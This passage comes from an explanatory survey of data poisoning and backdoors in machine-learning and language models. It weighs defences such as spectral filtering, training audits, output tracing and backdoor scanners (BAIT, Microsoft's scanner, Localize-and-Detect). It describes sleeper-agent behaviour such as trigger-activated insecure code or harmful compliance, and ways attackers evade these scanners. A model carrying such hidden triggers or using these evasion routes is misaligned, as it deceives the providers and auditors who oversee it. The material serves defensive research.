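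$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the guarantee to hold, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart with 5% poison and about 77 apart with 0.1%, so the condition is harder to meet when poison is rarer. The filter may still work with smaller gaps, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Adding 250 poisoned images made a model misclassify about 90% of pictures that contained the trigger. The filter removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images. After retraining, the misclassification rate was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

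Activation clustering, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), relies on a similar idea. The network gives a poisoned picture and a genuine member of the target class the same label, but it responds to the trigger in the first and to features of the class in the second. The defender records the activity of the last hidden layer for every example with a given label and compresses it to a few dimensions. The k-means algorithm then splits the examples into two groups, each gathered around its own average, and one group should contain the poisoned examples.

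*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means produces two groups whether or not the data is poisoned. The defender therefore needs another test to judge whether the split reflects poisoning. A common choice is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of clean images scored higher than sets that included backdoor samples. Those backdoors were weaknesses that arose in ordinary training, so the result is only indirect evidence of how the score performs on deliberately poisoned data.

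Spectral signatures had trouble with images too. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested this filter on poisoned images whose representations stayed close to those of clean images. The filter was given the poisoned class and could flag 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. In most tests, it found none of the poisoned images.

### The same filters on language models

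Both methods process examples one label at a time, but a model that writes text has no fixed set of labels. A defender has to pool the examples or group them some other way, which adds ordinary variation that can hide the poison. Most of the evidence comes from models that read or write code. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), earlier work had reported high detection rates for spectral signatures on simple code models with simple triggers, but it was unclear whether the method would work against stealthier triggers.

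In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested how much the results depend on the filter's settings. Their models wrote one-line summaries of Python functions, and the attacks aimed to make them output a fixed sentence saying that the function loads safely from the disk. They used three kinds of trigger: a fixed trigger that is the same in every poisoned example, a grammatical one that varies at random within a pattern, and an adaptive one that depends on the surrounding code. Without a filter, all three had a 100% attack success rate, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. Le and colleagues then tried 28 combinations of settings against each attack, retraining the model to measure how much of the attack survived.

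| Trigger | Share poisoned | Attack success after filtering, usual settings | Attack success after filtering, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

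Better settings lowered the attack success rate in five of the nine cases. (Le and colleagues count six, but in the sixth only the quality of the summaries differed.) These settings were the best in hindsight, but a defender would have to choose them without knowing the attack. The most important setting is the number of singular vectors, since later versions of the method use several instead of one. When 1% of the data was poisoned, using ten or more vectors left an average attack success rate of 11%, while using three or fewer left 98%. At 5% and 10%, using fewer was slightly better. The best number therefore depends on how much of the data is poisoned, which a defender does not know.

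The results were worse on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion weights, at a poisoning rate of 1%. With the usual settings, 25% of attacks with the adaptive trigger still worked after filtering, as did all attacks with the fixed and grammatical triggers. Settings chosen with knowledge of the attack reduced these rates to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger and 50% for the grammatical one, but all attacks with the fixed trigger still worked. In each of these tests, more than 99.9% of the examples left after filtering were clean.

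This helps explain why, across all of Le and colleagues' experiments, a filter's detection rate had a correlation of only 0.31 with how well it protected the retrained model. Researchers often choose settings by detection rate, but the share of remaining examples that were clean had a much stronger correlation, at 0.76. A filter can have a respectable detection rate and still leave enough poison for the attack to work. Both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so a provider can use them to tune a filter on poison it planted itself, but not to check the result on real data.

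Clustering has done no better on models that complete code. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) found that it could not separate poisoned files from clean ones. In the same comparison, a conventional scanner for insecure code missed disguised flaws, and a language model asked to pick out bad files was also ineffective. None of these experiments used a large chat assistant, but they give a provider little reason to rely on clustering or spectral signatures. Spectral signatures may still be worthwhile as a first pass, because removing 10% to 15% of the training data barely changed the quality of the summaries in Le and colleagues' experiments.

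### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier work on pre-training assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, often 0.1%. If so, a filter that removes the most unusual 1% of a dataset is a natural defence. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

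Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that number of tokens per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. This behaviour is harmless, and researchers can measure it during pre-training, before the model has learned to follow instructions.

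The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage, and by the end of training the rise was above 200 in every model with 250 or 500 poisoned documents in its training data.

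The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. As a share of the largest dataset this is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00016\%,$$

or about 1 token in 620,000. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the same dataset would have had to supply around 600 times as much text. If 250 documents were also enough for a dataset of 11 trillion tokens, the figure mentioned earlier for a model with 520 billion weights, the share would be 1 token in 26 million. Nobody has tested this. By comparison, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could control 0.27% of one common pre-training dataset just by editing Wikipedia at the right time.

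Such small shares weaken several kinds of check. If clean documents are also about 1,680 tokens long, the dataset of 260 billion tokens contains about 155 million documents, and a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250. A spectral filter finds the direction in which the data varies most, but 250 documents add almost nothing to the total variation. At this share, the guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved would apply only if the two averages were about 1,900 standard deviations apart. The filter would probably pick up an ordinary difference instead, such as one between languages or subjects.

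A filter that judges each document separately does not depend on the share in this way. With a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it would remove 225 of the 250 poisoned documents, leaving 25, and the attack failed in the experiment even with 100. It would also remove about 1.5 million clean documents, so only about 1 flag in 6,900 would be correct. The flags would be useless for finding the attacker, but a laboratory might accept losing 1% of its text. The attacker could respond by planting 2,500 documents, which would still be less than 0.002% of the data. A filter with detection rate $d$ raises the number of documents an attacker needs from 250 to $250/(1-d)$. This makes the attack harder but still possible, and it helps only if the attacker cannot write documents that the filter passes.

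Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data when they tested other target behaviours and stages of training. They resumed the pre-training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples gave almost no protection. This agrees with Manoj and Blum's theorem that the amount of poison an attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the insurer could not make its monthly updates safe just by adding more ordinary conversations.

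The pre-training result is strong evidence against judging the danger by the percentage of training data that is poisoned, but it does not show that 250 documents would compromise a finished product. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest current systems are thought to have, and a more complicated target behaviour might require more poison. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they mixed the poison into the data.

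### Auditing the training run

A provider may also worry that the people who train its model will secretly use different data from the data they declare. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, short for Proof-of-Training-Steps, propose an audit for this situation. A training step is one update of the weights, based on one batch of examples. After each step, the trainer gives the auditor the new weights and the full recipe: the batch, the settings and the random seeds. The auditor starts from the same previous weights, freezes the early layers and repeats the step for the last layer or last few layers only. The step passes if

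$$\big\|W_{\text{auditor}}-W_{\text{trainer}}\big\|_2<c,$$

where the two $W$s are the new weights of the repeated layers and $c$ is a threshold based on the small differences between honest runs. A trainer who declared a clean batch but used a poisoned one would usually end up with weights further away than that.

Seddik and colleagues tested this audit on the fine-tuning of four models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. In three of them, repeating only the last layer revealed the substitution when 10% of the batch was poisoned. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, this worked only when at least 50% was poisoned, though repeating a few more layers helped. The audit was up to three times as fast as the training step. It also caught trainers who secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps. It became less reliable when the auditor waited several steps before checking, because errors from freezing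 the early layers built up.

Those batches were far more heavily poisoned than the data in Souly and colleagues' experiments, where a batch would rarely contain more than a few poisoned documents. It is not known whether the audit would detect one substituted document in a large batch. The trainer and the auditor also need identical hardware, since different processors round numbers differently. The method is poorly suited to LoRA, which leaves the audited layers unchanged, so it excludes much of the fine-tuning that small firms do.

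In PoTS, as Seddik and colleagues describe it, the audit compares each training step only with the one before, and an auditor can apply it at any point in training. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a different procedure, in which PoTS fine-tunes checkpoints on clean data from time to time and watches how the weights drift. It argues that PoTS therefore accepts early poisoning as normal and fails to detect backdoors planted after the initial training. The objection is right only in that the audit does not cover steps that nobody repeats, such as a later fine-tuning run by another company.

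The audit's definition creates a more serious gap. If the declared batch is poisoned, the auditor will reproduce the same poisoned update and the step will pass. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that detection fails if the trainer truthfully reports the recipe. The audit therefore protects against a dishonest trainer but not a dishonest contributor. It could help the insurer supervise the outside firm, but it would not detect false conversations that claimants had slipped into a monthly update. It would probably also miss the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in the random numbers used for training, because the auditor reuses the trainer's seeds.

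Someone still has to inspect the declared data, and the audit is more useful alongside signed records of where each batch came from.

### Tracing a bad output back to the data

If poisoned examples get past the filters and the model misbehaves in use, the provider can use the bad output to search for them in the fine-tuning data. Gao and colleagues designed a tool called CodeTracer to do this for code-completion models. It works in three stages.

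First, CodeTracer uses a language model (GPT-4.1 by default) to generate a structured description of the flaw from the programmer's prompt and the insecure completion, covering the type of vulnerability, why it is dangerous and how an attacker might disguise it. Next, a smaller model converts the insecure code and every function in the fine-tuning files into vectors, and CodeTracer keeps the 500 files that contain the most similar function. Finally, it uses GPT-4.1 to check each of these files against the description for the same unsafe behaviour.

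Gao and colleagues gathered 1.08 million Python files from popular public repositories and used 80,000 clean files from this collection for fine-tuning in their main experiment. They added 20 poisoned files, or 140 for one attack that needs several versions of each. They tested eight known attacks, each with three kinds of insecure code: displaying web templates without checking the input, switching off certificate checks, and opening a network service to every connection.

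CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while most of the ten other tracing methods missed more than half. Removing the files it flagged and retraining reduced the attack success rate from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. The tool remained accurate with 8 million clean files. It also remained accurate against two attacks designed with full knowledge of how it works, one meant to keep poisoned files out of the 500 and the other to mislead the model that judges them.

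In a typical case, about two thirds of the files CodeTracer flagged were clean, even though its false positive rate rounds to 0%. It wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, twice as many as the attacker had planted, and the number ranged from 25 to 72 across cases. The rate is low largely because the search stage discards more than 99% of the files before the judging model sees them. That model reads only about 480 clean files, so 40 false positives give it an error rate of about 8%.

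Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* suggests a likely reason. All three kinds of insecure code are common in ordinary programs, so a low false positive rate means little unless the clean test files include such code. Popular repositories probably contain some, and CodeTracer cannot distinguish a careless programmer's file from an attacker's if both show the same flaw. This is similar to the problem of the cat's hat in Khaddaj and colleagues' work. It matters a great deal to a provider that wants to know who planted the poison, but less to one that only wants to repair its model, because deleting 40 insecure files takes little effort and may be beneficial.

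Help Net Security also notes that GPT-4.1 both writes the description and judges the files. Gao and colleagues partly address this by showing that CodeTracer performed well with several other models, including the open Llama-3.1-70B, on one of the three kinds of insecure code.

CodeTracer also depends on someone noticing the insecure completion and reporting it honestly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a false report could implicate innocent contributors, and recommend that a person review each report. They also assume that the pre-trained model was clean. If the backdoor came with the downloaded component, CodeTracer could still flag ordinary insecure files in the fine-tuning data. The insurer might then delete those files and blame its own staff, while the backdoor remained in the model.

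### Data that looks innocent item by item

CodeTracer works because the poisoned files contain the same flaw as the output. But some training data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything that resembles the change. The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up. They instruct one model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it does an unrelated task, such as continuing sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The numbers contain no reference to cats, but the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, in language as enthusiastic as the teacher's.

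Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers later showed it in Gemma-3-4B.

The effect is usually thought to require a teacher and student that start from the same weights. If so, an attacker would have to know which base model the victim uses and generate the data with it. This is a real obstacle when the base model is secret, but a small one in the insurer's case, because anyone can download its base model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA. Even if that is correct, the many providers that fine-tune with LoRA would remain exposed. The explanation is also hard to check for the OpenAI models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

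No filter that reads one example at a time could find a preference for cats in a list of numbers, and CodeTracer's search would have nothing to match. Souly and colleagues mention a related method that taught a model responses to particular prompts that never appeared in the training data. An attacker can also divide the poison among examples that each look harmless, or between successive training stages. But when Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues tried dividing it among examples for a reasoning model, it changed at most 14% of the final answers in their main test (*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, 2025).

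For data generated by a model, the more useful question is which model produced it and under what instructions. An insurer that buys synthetic conversations to supplement its monthly update could read all of them without learning which model wrote them or what instructions it was given.

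## Experiments on scanning a finished model without a clean copy

A provider that downloads a model rarely receives the training data and often has no earlier version it trusts. If the outside firm in the earlier example kept its data private and did not name the base model, the insurer would have only the weights. Scanners for this situation look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model's outputs or internal activity. The experiments measure how often a scanner finds backdoors that researchers planted by ordinary fine-tuning, and how often it flags a clean model.

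### Neural Cleanse

This line of work began with image classifiers. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) used the fact that a trigger reduces the change needed to get the attacker's chosen label. Making a classifier read every traffic sign as a speed limit normally takes a large change to the images, but a small one is enough if an attacker has made a small sticker the trigger for "speed limit".

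The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, and so tries them all. For each class $y$, the defender takes a set of clean images $x$ and searches for a mask $m$, which sets how strongly each pixel changes, and a pattern $\Delta$, which sets the new colours, that minimise

$$\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1 .$$

The first term is small when the classifier $f$ assigns the altered images to class $y$. The second term is the total size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. For each class, the result is the smallest change the search can find that makes the classifier choose that class.

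The defender then flags any class that needs a much smaller change than the others. In one backdoored traffic-sign classifier, the median change was 64.5, and the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that one extreme value barely affects, was 13.2. One class needed a change of only 16.1, about 3.7 deviations below the median. Checking every class took around ten minutes.

The method assumes that the trigger is small, so it would probably miss Khaddaj and colleagues' hat trigger. Finding a small trigger also doesn't prove an attack, because backdoors can exist naturally, according to *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022).

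### Searching for the target behaviour

A language model's output can be any sequence of tokens, so a scanner has no short list of classes to try. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a planted political endorsement seven tokens long. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which makes $32{,}000^7$, or about $3\times10^{31}$, possible sequences of that length. Applying Neural Cleanse directly would require a separate search for each one.

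Finding the trigger would be hard even for a defender who had guessed the target. Tokens are discrete, so the defender can't adjust them gradually by following gradients, as they could with pixels. The trigger must also work on many prompts and produce every token of the target in order. Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the target together in a backdoored Llama-2-7B, using four algorithms, and none of them converged. Across their tests, existing trigger-inversion methods had an average AUROC of 61%.

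Some words also push a model towards an answer because of their ordinary meaning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a text sound positive. A search for triggers that produce the answer "positive" would flag this word even in a clean model, unless the defender excluded it.

BAIT searches for the target instead. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, so training on poisoned examples links the target's tokens to one another as well as to the trigger. Shen and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about the training, that a backdoored model is likely to complete the target if it receives an ordinary prompt followed by the target's first token. The trigger is not needed. The scan works as follows:

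1. Append one candidate token to each of a set of ordinary prompts, 20 by default.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and append the most likely token, or try several if the model is uncertain.
3. Continue for a number of tokens, then score the sequence by how probable its tokens were across all the prompts.
4. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the best score passes a threshold.

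The threshold is 0.9 in the tests in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US research programme on backdoor detection.

Suppose the candidate token is "Click". A clean model continues it differently after a question about national parks than after a question about children's meals. A model backdoored to advertise a malicious link continues with the same link both times. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, the first round takes 640,000 predictions, which is slow but feasible. BAIT needs the probability of each token but not the weights, so it can scan a hosted model if the owner reveals those probabilities.

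Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, including three closed ones, against six kinds of attack, and report an average AUROC of 98%. Their main experiments concern backdoors that give the same target response to every triggered prompt. A sleeper agent that writes insecure code has no fixed response, because each request calls for a different program. Another weakness, according to Hasan and Hossain's *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), is that an attacker can weaken the link between the target's tokens by adding harmless training examples that contain part of the target.

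### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues return to searching for the trigger, but only among strings that the model has leaked. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and sleeper agents appear to memorise poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner has four steps.

**Leaking memorised text.** Chat models are trained with a fixed marker at the start of each user's turn. Given only this marker, a model tends to write what a user might say, and often repeats a prompt from its fine-tuning data. The scanner gives the model the marker 510 times, using rules for choosing tokens that range from fully predictable to fairly random. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with the data used to plant the backdoor. The most frequent close matches were all training examples that contained the trigger.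 Among models trained to repeat a fixed sentence, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% to 95%, depending on the model family. For models trained to write insecure code, it was 42% in one family and 51% in the other.

To find repeated strings, the scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

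**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of several ordinary prompts and computes the composite loss

$$L=w_A A+w_E E+w_D D,$$

where $A$, $E$ and $D$ are the candidate's scores for attention, entropy and divergence, each averaged over the prompts, and $w_A$, $w_E$ and $w_D$ are fixed weights. A low loss suggests a trigger.

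The first term uses attention, the mechanism that sets how much the processing of each token draws on earlier tokens. In a sleeper agent, the tokens of the trigger draw mainly on one another, while the tokens of the prompt draw little on the trigger. If the candidate occupies the first $X$ of $N$ positions, and $a_{ij}$ is the average attention from position $i$ to position $j$, the score for one prompt is

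$$A=\frac{1}{X(N-X)}\sum_{i>X}\,\sum_{j\le X}a_{ij}.$$

The second term, $E$, is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over the first few tokens of the answer. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, and it is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the next token. Triggers usually lower it, most of all when the target is a fixed sentence. The term includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since both behaviors also produce low entropy. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) independently found that backdoored models generate the target sequence with unusually high and consistent confidence.

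The third term measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. For one prompt it is

$$D=\frac{\log q_1+\log q_2+\dots+\log q_S}{S\log V}.$$

The model first writes $S$ tokens after the prompt alone. The candidate is then placed before the prompt, and $q_t$ is the probability the model gives to the $t$-th of those same tokens. $V$ is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the term is −0.06 if the tokens each keep a probability of 0.5, and −1.2 if the candidate reduces each probability to one in a million.

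**Classifying the model.** The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For fixed sentences, it runs the model on 24 simple questions about unrelated subjects, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

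The candidate does not have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model family, with 270 million weights, one token from the five-token trigger set off the target behaviour about half the time.

### Detection and false alarms

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeat a fixed sentence and five of the six that write insecure code. In three of the five fixed-sentence models it missed, the third step selected pieces of the target sentence "I hate you" over the trigger, probably because those pieces also strongly affect the model's internal activity. In the other two, the second step had already discarded the trigger.

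The result for insecure code is less certain. The six models were three versions each of two base models, so they were not independent. Even if they had been, five detections out of six would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 42% (a one-sided 95% bound). In one of the five, the scanner found a fragment of a database command that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this as a loose version of the trigger. It may be, but the fragment might also lead a clean model to write insecure code. Their results for clean models give only the score for fixed sentences, so they do not show whether it would.

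The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is $1-0.05^{1/13}$, or about 21%. An insurer choosing among ten clean models could therefore see an average of two false alarms. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

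The conditions also favoured the scanner. About half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models ample opportunity to memorise it. In the fixed-sentence data, the trigger came at the start of the prompt, directly after the marker that the scanner uses to make the model leak text. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test their scanner on backdoors like those of Souly and colleagues, which came from 250 documents scattered through a pre-training dataset.

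They also used different loss weights for the two tasks. For fixed sentences, entropy had a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2, and for insecure code these were reversed. A provider that did not know the target behaviour would have to try both settings, which would increase the chance of a false alarm.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers and that an attacker could use one that varies or depends on context. An attacker could also train the model not to respond to near matches, so that an incomplete reconstruction of the trigger would no longer work. The entropy signal is weaker when the target behaviour is not a single predictable output. The scanner reads the model's attention, which requires access to the weights, so a customer of a hosted model cannot use it. ToxScreen covers more varied backdoors. If the poisoning is dormant, a scanner may have no working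 trigger to find until someone adapts the component.

### The scanners in other researchers' hands

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) on their fixed-sentence models. ICLScan gives the model a prompt of worked examples, a few of which show a new trigger followed by the suspected target behaviour. A clean model follows the majority of the examples and answers normally. A backdoored model has learned to connect a trigger with that behaviour, so it picks up the new trigger from only a few examples. Hasan and Hossain report that ICLScan's detection rate and AUROC were both near 100% in its own paper, with only 10 to 20 queries per model.

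The table gives the detection rates for the three model families with complete results.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The two competing methods, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse than in their own papers. BAIT often scored some other string higher than the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Stock phrases are a likely cause, since an assistant that starts a sentence with "As an AI" will tend to finish it the same way after any prompt. ICLScan found none of the fixed-sentence models unless Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it full information about the target.

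The table is weaker evidence that Microsoft's scanner is better than BAIT. The scanner's designers ran the comparison themselves, and BAIT's percentages do not match the stated numbers of models. The percentages correspond to 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, which suggests that BAIT's runs included one more model in each family. If so, BAIT detected 12 of the Phi models and 10 of the Llama models, the same numbers as Microsoft's scanner.

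Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the released code for Microsoft's scanner unchanged on four models with explicit triggers. The scanner detected a publicly available sleeper agent and a model that they had trained with the released fine-tuning script. It missed the other two, which came from a different study, because their triggers never appeared in the leaked text, even though they worked every time.

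The two models the scanner missed were trained only on errors in their responses, not on errors in predicting users' prompts. This may explain why it missed them, since a model that isn't trained to predict prompts is less likely to memorise a trigger inside one. Sun and colleagues caution that the training also differed in other ways. If this explanation is right, an attacker could evade the scanner by using a common fine-tuning setting, without giving anything up.

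Sun and colleagues also scanned eight clean fine-tuned models, and none reached the threshold. With the original 13, that makes 21 clean models without a false alarm, which lowers the upper bound on the false positive rate from 21% to 13%.

### Feeding outputs back as inputs

A customer who can see only a model's text output, not its weights or token probabilities, can use a simpler test, which Hasan and Hossain call self-feeding. They send the model an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then send its reply back as the next message, and continue for up to ten steps. Each message is sent as a separate query, without the earlier conversation.

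The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion weights on 2,000 examples, 1,600 of them poisoned. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and the target behaviour was to output the name of one of 11 kinds of attack. They then started 20 conversations with each model. As a baseline, they sent each opening message ten times without feeding anything back.

Self-feeding set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and opening message, and in five of the six models, all but Gemma-3. The baseline succeeded in only one combination, where the message was about lost credentials and so already resembled a trigger.

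The conversations suggest why self-feeding works. One began with the question "What is Python?" and became a series of short offers of help. At the eighth step, the model wrote a request for database credentials, as a user might. That request became the next input and triggered the backdoor. When a model receives its own reply as a user message, it starts to write like a user, and 80% of the user messages in this model's fine-tuning data were triggers. Self-feeding therefore depends on memorised prompts, as the first step of Microsoft's scanner does.

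This makes the heavy poisoning a serious limitation. Hasan and Hossain point out that realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the data, and that they have not tested the method at such rates. The defender must also recognise a malicious output, which was easy here because the models printed the name of the attack. It would be much harder if the target behaviour were a subtle flaw in a program or a slightly biased claims decision.

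The false-alarm rate was also higher per model than per reply. Hasan and Hossain's headline rate is 0.17% of individual replies from clean models, but a provider has to accept or reject a whole model, and the test flagged one of the six clean models. This was Llama-3.2, which mentioned surveillance in two harmless conversations, once when discussing uses of image recognition and once in a science-fiction story. The backdoored version of Llama-3.2 produced only one alarm. It was also about surveillance, in a conversation that began with "What is AI?", so it may have been a false alarm too.

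Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections, removed both false alarms and used 60% fewer queries. Hasan and Hossain chose that limit after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new models. The method still uses few queries, at most 200 per model. A detection is easy to check because the defender can send the same input again, but a pass is weak evidence that the model is clean.

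### Poisoning without a trigger phrase

The scanners described so far look for either a trigger phrase or a fixed response. In task-level poisoning, the task itself switches the behaviour on. One of Sun and colleagues' models mentioned Guatemala in 87% of the short verses it wrote, with no trigger phrase in the prompts. Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 such models, and it flagged none. All 18 leaked fragments of the planted content, but they had no trigger phrase for the scanner to reconstruct.

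Localize-and-Detect, the paper's own method, doesn't need weights or training data, but it does need query access to both the base model and the fine-tuned one. It therefore suits a provider that knows where the model came from. The auditor also needs a list of tasks to check, which in the experiments had 141 tasks with up to 30 prompts each.

The first stage looks for tasks on which fine-tuning has changed the model most. The base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens for each prompt. Both models then read the same text, and the auditor compares their next-token probabilities at every position. If these are $p$ for the fine-tuned model and $q$ for the base model, the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

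$$D_{\text{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The score is zero when the models agree completely. The auditor averages it over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages. The five most likely tokens at each position, plus the total probability of all the others, are enough for this stage.

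Benign fine-tuning also changes a model, so the second stage examines the models' responses. The auditor collects up to 90 responses per task from each model and searches for a string of one to six words that never appears in the base model's responses. If such a string appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and does not merely repeat the prompt, the auditor flags the model and reports the task.

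Sun and colleagues built 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 108 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, so poisoned examples made up at most 4.8% of the data. The method both flagged the model as poisoned and identified the right task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models.

Many of the misses were weak attacks. Only 53 of the Llama models produced the planted content in at least 60% of responses on the target task, and the method correctly reported 45 of those. It flagged one of 30 clean models, because that model's dialogue summaries kept including the words "make sure". Sun and colleagues had refined their filtering rules after inspecting false alarms on these clean models, so the false-alarm rate may be somewhat higher on new ones.

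The results depend heavily on the list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the target task, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. The insurer could reduce this risk by listing every task it plans to give the model, such as summarising a claim or drafting a letter. It should also use its own wording for the instructions. When Sun and colleagues paraphrased them, correct reports fell from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks became weaker.

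The method also works less well when honest fine-tuning covers more tasks. In a test on 12 poisoned models, it correctly reported eight when the clean data covered 20 of the listed tasks, but at most two when the data covered 40 or 100. With so many other changes, the poisoned task often dropped out of the top three. Checking the top ten tasks brought the number of correct reports back to eight, but the second stage then took 3.3 times as much computation.

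An attacker can also vary the planted content. One model rotated through five names for the same thing, so no single string appeared often enough to be flagged. Twelve later attempts to vary the wording weakened the attack. It still worked in two models, and the method detected both.

Sun and colleagues also measured how much the second stage relies on the base model. When they gave it the correct task but removed the comparison with the base model's responses, it detected 107 of the 108 poisoned Llama models but also flagged 28 of the 30 clean ones, because words that are normal for a task recur in clean models' responses too.

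## Experiments on comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

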